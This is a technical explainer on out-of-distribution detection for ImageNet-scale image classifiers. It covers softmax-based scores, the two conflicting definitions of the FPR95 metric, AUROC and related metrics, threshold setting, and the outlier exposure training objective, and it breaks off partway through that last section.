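# Outlier exposure, the FPR95 metric and out-of-distribution detection at ImageNet scale

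## The task of detecting out-of-distribution images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a machine-learning model learned to handle. An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and an OOD image shows none of them. An OOD detector is meant to flag such images before anyone acts on the classifier's answer, so that a person can take over, or the system can move to a safe state or give no prediction. One way to build a detector is outlier exposure, in which the classifier also receives irrelevant pictures during training and is trained to give low-confidence predictions for them. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that outlier exposure came close to perfect scores on the usual small benchmarks but struggled on tests built around ImageNet, a much larger collection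 of photographs. The following pages are mainly about why that happens and whether newer results change it.

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) ran 10,000 plant photographs through a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. The photographs showed 110 species missing from those classes, including the dandelion (*Taraxacum officinale*). Huang and Li accepted a photograph if the classifier's confidence in its top class exceeded a threshold, which they had set so that 95 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs would pass. At that threshold, 63.69 percent of the plant photographs also passed. This share of wrongly accepted images is the metric called FPR95.

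### Why the classifier names a class anyway

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class. These numbers, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's probabilities sum to one over the known classes, with no probability left for "none of these". The classifier therefore assigns an image of a dandelion to some ImageNet class, whatever the logits are.

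The exponential in the softmax makes a classifier less likely to spread its probability thinly over many classes, even when an image belongs to none of them. If one logit out of 1,000 exceeds all the others by 5, its class gets a probability of 13 percent; with a lead of 10, it gets 96 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many overconfident predictions to the exponential's fast growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91 percent. Ordinary training does little to prevent such overconfidence, since every training image has a correct class and the training loss falls as the probability of that class rises.

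*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves an extreme version of the problem for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where each logit changes linearly with the factor. For almost every starting input, one logit has a larger slope than the rest, so its lead grows without limit and the top probability tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes share the same linear part in a region.

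Pixel values are bounded, so no photograph can be that far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a remedy by adding an extra class designed so that its probability dominates far from the training data. Neither result settles the case of the dandelion, which is an ordinary photograph and probably lies close to the training images.

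### What counts as in-distribution

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution the classifier learned from. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, formally defines a distribution as out-of-distribution (OOD) if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has practically none. In practice, whether an image is OOD depends on the classifier's list of classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) defines an image as OOD if it contains no object from any of those classes, even in the background.

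Most experiments take their class list from one of a few datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at far higher resolution.

The same image can be ID for one list of classes and OOD for another. CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs, so a dog of any breed is ID. ImageNet-1K lists individual breeds and has no general dog class, so a breed missing from the list is OOD, even if it closely resembles a listed one. Deciding whether an image is OOD can require care with class names. The keywords for ImageNet's orangutan class include both the word "orangutan" and the Latin name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan matches only the first, and Bitterwolf and colleagues do not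 count it as OOD. They do count the northern elephant seal as OOD, because it has no external ears and so cannot belong to ImageNet's sea lion class.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes an OOD score $S(x)$ for each image $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues use higher scores for less familiar images, so the detector flags $x$ as OOD when $S(x) \ge \lambda$. Other papers reverse the sign, but the method is equivalent.

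Researchers usually set the threshold $\lambda$ using only ID images, so that a large share of them, commonly 95 percent, stays below it. The result can look surprisingly lax, because many ImageNet photographs get low probabilities. For two ImageNet classifiers that Bitterwolf and colleagues compared, an older ResNet-50 and a stronger Vision Transformer, an image passes as ID if its top probability is above 38 percent.

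The simplest scores use nothing except the logits:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k, \qquad S_{\text{max}}(x) = -\max_k z_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline, and new methods are still expected to beat it. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score, with an optional temperature that rescales the logits; the formula above sets it to 1. The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax, so the energy score measures the total evidence for all classes. It differs from the maximum logit by at most $\log K$, about 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

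A classifier with three classes is enough to show how the scores part company.

| Logits | MSP score | Maximum-logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 9, 8) | −0.94 | −12 | −12.07 |
| B: (5, 2, 1) | −0.94 | −5 | −5.07 |
| C: (12, 12, 5) | −0.50 | −12 | −12.69 |

The logits of A are those of B with 7 added to each. The common factor $e^7$ cancels in the softmax, so both images get the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and therefore the same MSP score. The other two scores rate B as much less familiar because they depend on the overall size of the logits. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number similar top probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of −11.19 and −7.11.

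Logit size is useful because unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller activations. Wang and colleagues observed this in the layer just before the logits, and they attribute the good results of the maximum logit and energy to it. But logit size can also mislead. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes generally receive larger logits than others on ID images, whatever the image shows, so an unfamiliar image that resembles one of those classes would look more familiar than it should. The paper proposes subtracting each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

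Image C shows a different weakness of MSP. Two classes tie with high logits, as might happen with a dog that resembles two similar breeds. MSP ranks C as the least familiar of the three images, although the classifier has strong evidence for both classes, while energy ranks it as the most familiar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues argued that this weakness matters more as classes become more numerous and more similar. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image. Consistent with their argument, replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised AUROC by 0.14 percentage points on CIFAR-10, by 2 on ImageNet-1K and by almost 10 on Places365, a collection of scene images.

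Scores that treat larger logits as a sign of familiarity, such as energy and the maximum logit, do not always beat MSP. On Huang and Li's plant images, energy wrongly accepted 64.91 percent, slightly more than MSP, but it did better on average across their four test sets (71.03 against 76.96 percent). *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found a different winner for each of three networks: MSP for ResNet-50d, energy for MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit for the Swin Transformer. The difference comes from the logits below the top one, which raise familiarity in the energy score, lower it in MSP and do not affect the maximum logit. Which treatment works best seems to depend on the network.

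### Semantic and covariate shift

Semantic shift changes which classes appear, while covariate shift changes how the known classes look, through blur, weather or a different style of picture. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, with $X$ for the image and $C$ for its class, covariate shift alters $P(X)$ and leaves $P(C \mid X)$ unchanged, while semantic shift alters $P(C \mid X)$ and leaves $P(X)$ unchanged. This description of semantic shift is an idealisation, since pictures of a new class are new inputs and will rarely leave $P(X)$ unchanged.

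A blurred photograph of a dog has undergone only covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues treat it as ID, and a good classifier should still label it "dog". But a detector cannot directly distinguish covariate shift from a new class. Blur may well shrink the logits just as an unfamiliar object would, and if the detector then rejects the picture, the benchmark counts an error, even though the warning might have been useful to whoever runs the camera. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a breed missing from ImageNet-1K is the opposite case, since its class is new but its appearance has hardly changed.

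Many test sets mix differences in content with other differences, such as composition. A detector can tell landscape photographs from ImageNet photographs by their composition, without having learned much about classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe open-set recognition and OOD detection as closely related problems that developed separately. Researchers in open-set recognition usually avoid the mixing by splitting a single dataset, training on some of its classes and testing on the rest. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, aimed for a similar separation at ImageNet scale by drawing OOD images from a larger ImageNet collection gathered in the same way as ImageNet-1K. One of their examples is a *Tyrannosaurus*, which a classifier has to distinguish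 from its triceratops class.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Near-OOD images are harder to tell from ID images than far-OOD images are. For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues sort test sets into near and far by content. When CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, other small pictures of objects are near, and digits, textures and scenes are far. Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to do this for the 1,000 varied classes of ImageNet-1K, so they group its test sets by how badly existing detectors perform on them. A new kind of detector could therefore do better on ImageNet's near sets than on its far ones.

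Human judgement is also a poor guide to which images are hardest to detect. The best detector in a comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues measures how far an image lies from the training classes in the network's internal features. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of ID images, it accepted 98 percent of photographs of the Galápagos fur seal, which the network often classified as a sea lion, as many people would. It also accepted 84 percent of the donut images, mostly as bagels. Another feature-based score on the same kind of network accepted every plain white image, though few people would consider these hard.

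### Three families of methods

One cannot collect a representative set of OOD images in advance and train a second classifier to detect them, because OOD includes everything outside the class list. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that there is no way to randomly sample the concepts that might appear in use, and they doubt that a "true" OOD distribution always exists. Any test set therefore depends on its creators' choices, and a good result on it applies only to the kinds of images they included.

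Huang and Li argue that OOD detection gets harder as the number of known classes grows. When they trained a network on random subsets of ImageNet with 700 images per class, the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34 percent with 50 classes to 76.94 percent with 1,000. They suggest that more classes create more ways for an image to be OOD. This is not obvious, since each added class also reduces the range of images that count as OOD. It may matter more that an unfamiliar image has more classes to resemble.

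Some detection methods, called post-hoc methods, leave the network unchanged and compute a score from it after training. Examples are the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the maximum logit and the energy score. These methods add almost no computation and work on any existing classifier, but they depend on what the network learned in ordinary training.

Training without outliers means changing how the classifier is trained while still using only ID images. Huang and Li's method, MOS, divides the 1,000 classes into eight broad groups, such as animals, plants and artefacts, and adds an "others" class to each. A photograph of a dog then has the label "others" in every group except animals, so ID images serve as outliers for the groups they don't belong to. At test time, an image counts as OOD if "others" gets a high probability in all eight groups. On photographs of the 110 plant species, MOS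 cut the share wrongly accepted as ID from 63.69 to 9.28 percent.

Training with outliers uses images from outside the class list, called auxiliary outliers, to stand in for unknown outliers. Outlier exposure uses real photographs and pushes the network's predictions on them towards equal probability for every class. Liu and colleagues use such photographs to raise the energy of outliers directly, while Hein and colleagues train on artificial noise to avoid relying on any particular kind of image. A network trained with outliers still needs a score at test time, often plain MSP.

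Training on auxiliary outliers is useful only if it also helps the model detect outliers from classes that are not among them. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that auxiliary and test outliers share no classes. The first version of their benchmark let the classes overlap, which turned the test into ordinary supervised classification.

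## What FPR95 measures and why it became the standard

Researchers test whether training on auxiliary outliers has helped by measuring how well a detector separates ID from OOD test images. At any threshold, a detector can make two kinds of error, flagging ID images and accepting OOD images. Lowering the threshold raises the first error rate and reduces the second. FPR95 fixes one of these rates at 5 percent and reports the other. Papers differ on which rate they fix, so the name refers to two different metrics.

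### The ROC curve, AUROC and AUPR

Suppose a detector gives five ID images the OOD scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four OOD images the scores 3.5, 5, 7 and 8. It flags every image that scores at or above a threshold. As the threshold falls from above 8, the detector catches the OOD images at 8 and 7, then wrongly flags the ID image at 6, then catches the OOD image at 5. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the results at every threshold, with the share of ID images flagged on the horizontal axis and the share of OOD images caught on the vertical axis. At a threshold of 5, the detector flags 20 percent of the ID images and catches 75 percent of the OOD images. At 3.5, it flags 40 percent of the ID images and catches all the OOD images.

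AUROC is the area under this curve. Here it is 85 percent, because the OOD image has the higher score in 17 of the 20 pairs of one ID and one OOD image.

A second curve plots precision, the share of flagged images that really are OOD, against the share of OOD images caught. The area under it is called AUPR. Precision, and therefore AUPR, depends on the ratio of OOD to ID images in the test. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which introduced outlier exposure, used one OOD image for every five ID images. At that ratio a random detector has an AUPR of about 17 percent, compared with 50 percent when the numbers are equal. AUPR also changes if ID images are the ones to be detected, so some papers report both AUPR-Out and AUPR-In.

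### Two metrics with one name

In a detection task, the "positive" class is the one the detector is looking for. The true positive rate is the share of positives it finds, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives it mistakes for positives. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95 percent. If ID images are positive, it is the share of OOD images the detector accepts:

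$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{ID-positive}} = P(S_{\text{OOD}} < \lambda), \quad \text{where } P(S_{\text{ID}} < \lambda) = 0.95$$

If OOD images are positive, it is the share of ID images the detector flags:

$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{OOD-positive}} = P(S_{\text{ID}} \ge \lambda'), \quad \text{where } P(S_{\text{OOD}} \ge \lambda') = 0.95$$

The two definitions use different thresholds, $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$, and count different mistakes. AUROC is the same either way, because swapping the positive and negative classes only reflects the ROC curve across a diagonal.

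The difference can be large. Suppose the OOD scores of ID images are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of OOD images with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The score of a random OOD image minus that of a random ID image then has mean 3 and standard deviation $\sqrt{5}$, so AUROC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{5})$, or 91 percent, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

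The ID-positive FPR95 uses a threshold of 1.645, at which the detector accepts 95 percent of ID images. It also accepts the OOD images that score below the threshold, a share of $\Phi((1.645-3)/2)$, or about 25 percent. The OOD-positive FPR95 uses a threshold of $3 - 2 \times 1.645 = -0.29$, at which the detector flags 95 percent of OOD images. This threshold is below the average ID score, so the detector also flags about 61 percent of ID images.

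| ID deviation | OOD deviation | Distance between means | AUROC | ID-positive FPR95 | OOD-positive FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 91% | 25% | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 91% | 61% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 91% | 40% | 40% |

The second row swaps the two deviations, which also swaps the two FPR95 values, so the first detector is much better than the second by one definition and much worse by the other. The definitions agree when the deviations are equal, as in the third row.

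### Where the two usages come from

FPR95 was already common in image matching, where the task is to decide whether small patches from two photographs show the same physical point. *Learning Local Image Descriptors with Deep Siamese and Triplet Convolutional Networks* (2015) reports the share of non-matching pairs that a method accepts when it accepts 95 percent of matching pairs. Balntas, Johns and colleagues (2016) use the same measure in *PN-Net*, following an earlier protocol. According to Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues, researchers evaluated most learned patch features this way.

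*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) is an early example of an OOD detection paper that treats ID images as the positive class. It defines FPR95 as the probability of mistaking an OOD image for an ID one when the detector accepts 95 percent of ID images. Its detector, ODIN, divides the logits by a large temperature and slightly alters each image to raise its top probability. *Loss Estimators Improve Model Generalization* (2021) uses both ODIN and this definition. Huang and Li also treat ID images as the positive class in their figure of 63.69 percent for plant photographs, as do Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

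Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich made OOD images the positive class. For the metric, they cite the two patch-matching papers above and *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018). The patch-matching papers are a precedent for measuring false positives at a 95 percent true positive rate, but they have no OOD class. The third paper is much closer to the OOD-positive definition, since its stated aim is to detect a chosen share of "alien" inputs, such as 95 percent, with as few false alarms as possible.

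Zhang and colleagues also treat OOD images as positive in OpenOOD v1.5. They cite the machine-learning convention that the anomaly is the positive class, and give Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent. But *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) lists Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper as ID-positive. It also lists Huang and Li's as OOD-positive, although they set their threshold to accept 95 percent of ID images. The safest check is whether a paper sets its threshold to accept 95 percent of ID images or to detect 95 percent of OOD images.

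As a result, published FPR95 figures are easy to confuse. For outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich report 9.5 percent, which is the share of ID images flagged as OOD. Shen and colleagues report 13.76 percent, which is the share of OOD images accepted as ID. The experiments also used different auxiliary and test outliers, so the gap does not show that either network was better.

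FPR95 became a standard alongside AUROC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that every OOD detection paper they reviewed reported AUROC, and most also reported a result at a fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues used AUROC in their main tables and put FPR95 in an online spreadsheet.

### The choice of operating point

In support of FPR95, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich argued that a strict threshold allows clear comparisons among strong detectors, and that catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms can be very useful in practice.

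A fair practical criticism of AUROC is that it averages over all thresholds, whereas a detector in use has only one. Up to 50 of AUROC's 100 points come from thresholds at which the detector flags more than half of the ID images as OOD, and few people would run a detector that way.

Which error rate to hold fixed depends on the application. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues describe a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples. If it mistakes an unknown species for a known one, the scientists may draw false conclusions, so they might insist on detecting 95 percent of unknown insects and check every flagged insect themselves. A service that sorts ordinary photographs would more likely limit the share of photographs it wrongly rejects. The OOD-positive metric suits the insect survey, and the ID-positive metric suits the photo service.

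Neither case explains why the number should be 95. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich themselves used 90 percent for text classifiers, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that some papers use 80. The detector in the first row of the table accepts 37 percent of OOD images if the threshold accepts 99 percent of ID images, 25 percent at 95, 20 percent at 90 and 14 percent at 80. The detector in the third row accepts 40 percent of OOD images at 95 and also 14 percent at 80, so the 15-point gap between the two detectors at 95 disappears at 80.

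FPR95 also depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. Liang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on images of Gaussian noise, with MSP as the score. The threshold that accepted 95 percent of ID images also accepted 99.2 percent of the noise, whereas a random detector would have accepted 95 percent. Yet the AUROC was 84.3 percent. Most of the noise must have scored lower than most CIFAR-100 images, but almost none of it scored as low as the bottom 5 percent of them. A threshold that rejected 30 percent of ID images must therefore have rejected more than half of the noise. On small pictures of scenes, the same classifier had a better FPR95 (82.2 percent) but a worse AUROC (73.9 percent).

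FPR95 and AUROC can also rank methods differently. Shen and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with 800 other classes as auxiliary outliers. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, their method improved the ID-positive FPR95 from 69.17 to 63.57 percent but worsened AUROC from 85.78 to 80.78 percent. The new method is better for someone who must accept 95 percent of ID images, but it may well be worse for someone who can reject more of them.

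### Differences between strong detectors and sampling error

Strong detectors look further apart by FPR95 than by AUROC. When Liang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and crops from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, as OOD images, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7 to 4.3 percent but raised AUROC only from 95.3 to 99.1 percent. Some of this contrast arises because AUROC has little room to rise near 100 percent. ODIN cut the gap between AUROC and 100 percent by a factor of about five, from 4.7 to 0.9 points, and cut FPR95 by a factor of about eight.

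Liang and colleagues also tuned their method to minimise FPR95, choosing the temperature and the size of the alteration on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test dataset. Zhang and colleagues instead choose settings by AUROC, on validation images whose OOD classes do not appear in the test. A method's FPR95 ranking in their benchmark could therefore change if they tuned it for FPR95.

Larger differences are only helpful if they are also more certain. Bitterwolf and colleagues' ImageNet test set, called NINCO, has 5,879 OOD images, which Zhang and colleagues pair with 45,000 ID images. If a detector accepts a share $p$ of $n$ independently drawn OOD images, the standard error of that share is

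$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{5879}} \approx 0.0056$$

for the detector in the first row of the table. This gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 percentage points on either side. The threshold is itself an estimate, but with 45,000 ID images it adds less than 0.1 points.

The OOD-positive FPR95 of the same detector is much less certain, with an interval of about ±4.2 points. Its threshold depends on the lowest-scoring 5 percent of OOD images, only 294 in total. The threshold also falls where ID scores are dense, so a small error in it changes the decision for many ID images.

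Now suppose a better method increases the distance between the two means from 3 to 3.1. AUROC rises by 0.7 points and the ID-positive FPR95 falls by 1.6 points, but AUROC also has a smaller standard error, about 0.27 points against 0.59 for FPR95. The improvement is about 2.6 standard errors by AUROC and 2.7 by FPR95, so it looks bigger in FPR95 but isn't noticeably easier to establish. When researchers compare two detectors on the same images, part of the sampling error cancels, so smaller differences can be meaningful by either metric.

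FPR95 also varies between training runs, and this variation can be larger than the sampling error. Shen and colleagues trained GReg, a variant of outlier exposure, three times on ImageNet-1K, and its FPR95 had a standard deviation of 4.27 points across runs. A difference of one or two points between single runs is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, even on a large test set.

### Setting the threshold without OOD images

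The ID-positive FPR95 has a practical advantage, since anyone with a sample of ID images can set its threshold. Setting the OOD-positive threshold requires a representative sample of the OOD images that will appear in use, which is usually unavailable.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues found a partial way around this. Their method needs a clean sample of known classes and an unlabelled sample that contains a share $\alpha$ of aliens. If $F_0$, $F_a$ and $F_m$ are the cumulative distributions of the scores for known classes, aliens and the mixture, then

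$$F_m = (1-\alpha)F_0 + \alpha F_a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F_a = \frac{F_m - (1-\alpha)F_0}{\alpha}.$$

The method estimates $F_0$ and $F_m$ from the two samples, calculates $F_a$, and places the threshold so that only 5 percent of aliens fall below it. It doesn't need labels for the aliens, but it requires $\alpha$ or an upper limit on it. A limit that is too high causes more false alarms. Future aliens must also come from the same distribution as those in the sample.

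The division by $\alpha$ magnifies estimation errors when aliens are rare. Their theorem gives a sample size that guarantees the intended detection rate to within a margin $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$:

$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

For a margin of five percentage points and 95 percent confidence, each sample needs about 315,000 examples if 10 percent of the mixture is alien, and about 35 million if 1 percent is. These sizes are for the worst case, and smaller samples can be enough in practice. In simulations with up to 10,000 examples per sample, the method generally reached its target when both the sample and the share of aliens were large, but often fell short when they were small.

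Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that researchers usually evaluate each OOD dataset separately, so even a fixed-threshold metric may use a different threshold for each one. This is a good objection to the OOD-positive FPR95, but it does not apply to the ID-positive version, whose threshold stays the same as long as the ID images do.

A fixed threshold can perform very differently across OOD datasets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN with SNGP, a network whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process, using CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. With each method's threshold set to accept 95 percent of ID images, ODIN accepted 4.30 percent of Tiny ImageNet but 50.92 percent of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. SNGP accepted 14.11 percent of Tiny ImageNet and 4.95 percent of SVHN. When they instead chose ODIN's threshold using CIFAR-100 as a validation set, ODIN accepted only 17.00 percent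 of SVHN but flagged 19.56 percent of ID images as OOD.

Averaging the Tiny ImageNet and SVHN results gives 27.6 percent for ODIN and 9.5 percent for SNGP. These averages don't show that ODIN was better on Tiny ImageNet. An average of ID-positive values can still be read as the share of OOD images the detector would accept if they came equally often from each dataset.

An average of OOD-positive values has no such meaning. Suppose ID scores have mean 0 and two OOD datasets have means 2 and 6, all with standard deviation 1. Catching 95 percent of the nearer dataset means flagging 36 percent of ID images, while catching 95 percent of the farther one means flagging almost none. The average is 18 percent, but no single threshold flags only 18 percent of ID images and catches 95 percent of each dataset. Even catching 95 percent of an equal mixture of the two requires flagging 24 percent of ID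 images.

A threshold set on ID images can also fail under covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues test such shifts separately by adding corrupted images, other artistic styles and newly collected photographs to the ImageNet ID test set. If a shift raised every ID score by 0.5 in the two-normals example, the old threshold would flag 12.6 percent of ID images instead of 5. Ordinary FPR95 would not reflect this increase, because researchers set and test its threshold on ID images of the same kind.

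### Rare outliers and false alarms

Neither version of FPR95 depends on how common OOD images are in use, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images, of which 1 percent are OOD, and its detector has an ID-positive FPR95 of 25 percent. The detector catches 75 of the 100 OOD images. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 ID images, which is 495 false alarms, so only about 13 percent of its 570 alarms are correct.

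Even a detector with an FPR95 of 0 would raise the same 495 false alarms, because the metric fixes their rate in advance. It would catch all 100 OOD images, but only 17 percent of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false alarms requires moving the threshold. For the detector in the first row of the table, raising it from 1.645 to 2.5 cuts the false alarms from 495 to 61, while the OOD images caught fall only from 75 to 60. If a person has to check each alarm, this is probably a better setting than the threshold FPR95 uses.

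With the OOD-positive threshold, the same detector would catch 95 OOD images but raise about 6,080 false alarms. That could be acceptable if missing an OOD image is dangerous and checking an alarm takes little effort, but most users would find it impractical.

AUROC is also unaffected by how common OOD images are, which researchers describe as both a strength and a weakness. *SG-OIF* (2025) uses AUROC to measure how well a score separates noisy from clean data, and recommends it as less sensitive to class imbalance than AUPR. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that AUROC can mislead when one class is more common. Both points are right, because a metric that stays the same when the proportion of outliers changes cannot show what happens when outliers are rare.

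AUPR does depend on the proportion of OOD images, but only on the proportion in the test set. At the threshold of 1.645, the example detector's alarms are correct 94 percent of the time with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, 75 percent with one OOD image for every five ID images, and 13 percent with one in a hundred. An AUPR from a balanced test would therefore be far too high for a system that rarely encounters OOD images. Anyone who can estimate how common OOD images are can calculate the expected number of alarms directly from the two error rates.

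Some of the 495 false alarms may be useful, however, because an OOD benchmark counts a false alarm even when the classifier would have misclassified the flagged image. This could matter a great deal on ImageNet, where the ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues tested misclassifies about 24 percent of ID images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compares detecting outliers with detecting images that the classifier gets wrong. Both tasks use the same AUROC formula with different labels, and the paper warns of pitfalls in using the outlier label. An OOD benchmark also penalises a detector for correctly accepting a supposedly OOD test image that actually shows a known class.

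### Alternatives to FPR95

Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", the average of the two error rates at the FPR95 threshold. One of these rates is always 5 percent, so the detection error equals 2.5 percentage points plus half of FPR95 and contains no new information. *Loss Estimators Improve Model Generalization* uses the same name for a different metric, the lowest error over all thresholds.

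Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a more substantial change because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how much the ID and OOD scores overlap. If every ID image scores 0.49 and every OOD image scores 0.51, AUROC is 100 percent and FPR95 is 0, but a slight error in the threshold could make the detector misclassify every image in one of the groups. They argue that a detector with a wide gap between the two groups is safer, because many thresholds would separate them.

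Their metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), requires scores between 0 and 1. It plots the share of ID images flagged and the share of OOD images accepted against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves. The area under the first curve equals the average ID score, and the area under the second equals 1 minus the average OOD score. The metric therefore simplifies to

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \overline{S}_{\text{ID}} - \overline{S}_{\text{OOD}}}{2},$$

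where the bars denote averages. Lower is better, and the value is 0 if every ID image scores 0 and every OOD image scores 1. In the example with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, it is 0.49, close to the 0.5 of a useless detector.

This formula can also give a less accurate detector a better score. Suppose another detector gives 90 percent of ID images a score of 0 and the rest a score of 1, with the proportions reversed for OOD images. It misclassifies 10 percent of the images, but its AUTC is 0.1, far better than that of the detector that separates the groups perfectly. Similarly, in the comparison of ODIN and SNGP on Tiny ImageNet, ODIN had the higher AUROC (99.11 against 97.38 percent) and accepted fewer OOD images at the 95 percent threshold, but its AUTC was worse (33.57 against 26.42 percent).

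Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC. If one stretched the gap between 0.49 and 0.51 across most of the range from 0 to 1 and moved the threshold to match, the detector would make the same decisions but have a much better AUTC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. They add that AUTC gives both kinds of error equal weight, and that pushing scores towards 0 and 1 may make them worse as probabilities. They also leave open whether a wider gap improves detection on new kinds of OOD images, which is the main reason to want one.

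Zhang and colleagues define the formal goal of OOD detection using another quantity, open space risk. It is the share of OOD images accepted, divided by the sum of that share and the share of ID images accepted. For the example detector at its ID-positive threshold, this is $0.25/(0.25+0.95)$, or about 21 percent. The definition weights the two distributions equally, as if half of the images were OOD. If only 1 percent were OOD, about 0.3 percent of the accepted images would be OOD (25 of 9,430). Open space risk also has to be combined with a minimum acceptance rate for ID images, because a detector could otherwise reduce it by rejecting nearly everything.

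Humblot-Renaux and colleagues still recommend a fixed threshold. They recommend choosing it from ID images or a separate validation set of OOD images, using it for every OOD test dataset, and reporting both error rates. The ID-positive FPR95 already meets this recommendation, since its threshold comes from ID images and its other error rate is always 5 percent. The OOD-positive version does not, because its threshold comes from the test outliers.

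## How outlier exposure trains a classifier

Outlier exposure adds a second term to the classifier's loss. This term pushes the classifier's predictions on auxiliary outliers towards equal probability for every class, which lowers their maximum softmax probability (MSP).

### The objective

When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure in 2018, they fine-tuned image classifiers to minimise

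$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big],$$

where $D_{\text{in}}$ is the labelled ID data, $D_{\text{aux}}$ is the set of auxiliary outliers and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction. It averages the negative log-probabilities of all $K$ classes, so it becomes large if even a few classes get tiny probabilities. Its minimum is $\log K$, which it reaches when every class has probability $1/K$. That is 1.39 for four classes and 6.91 for 1,000.

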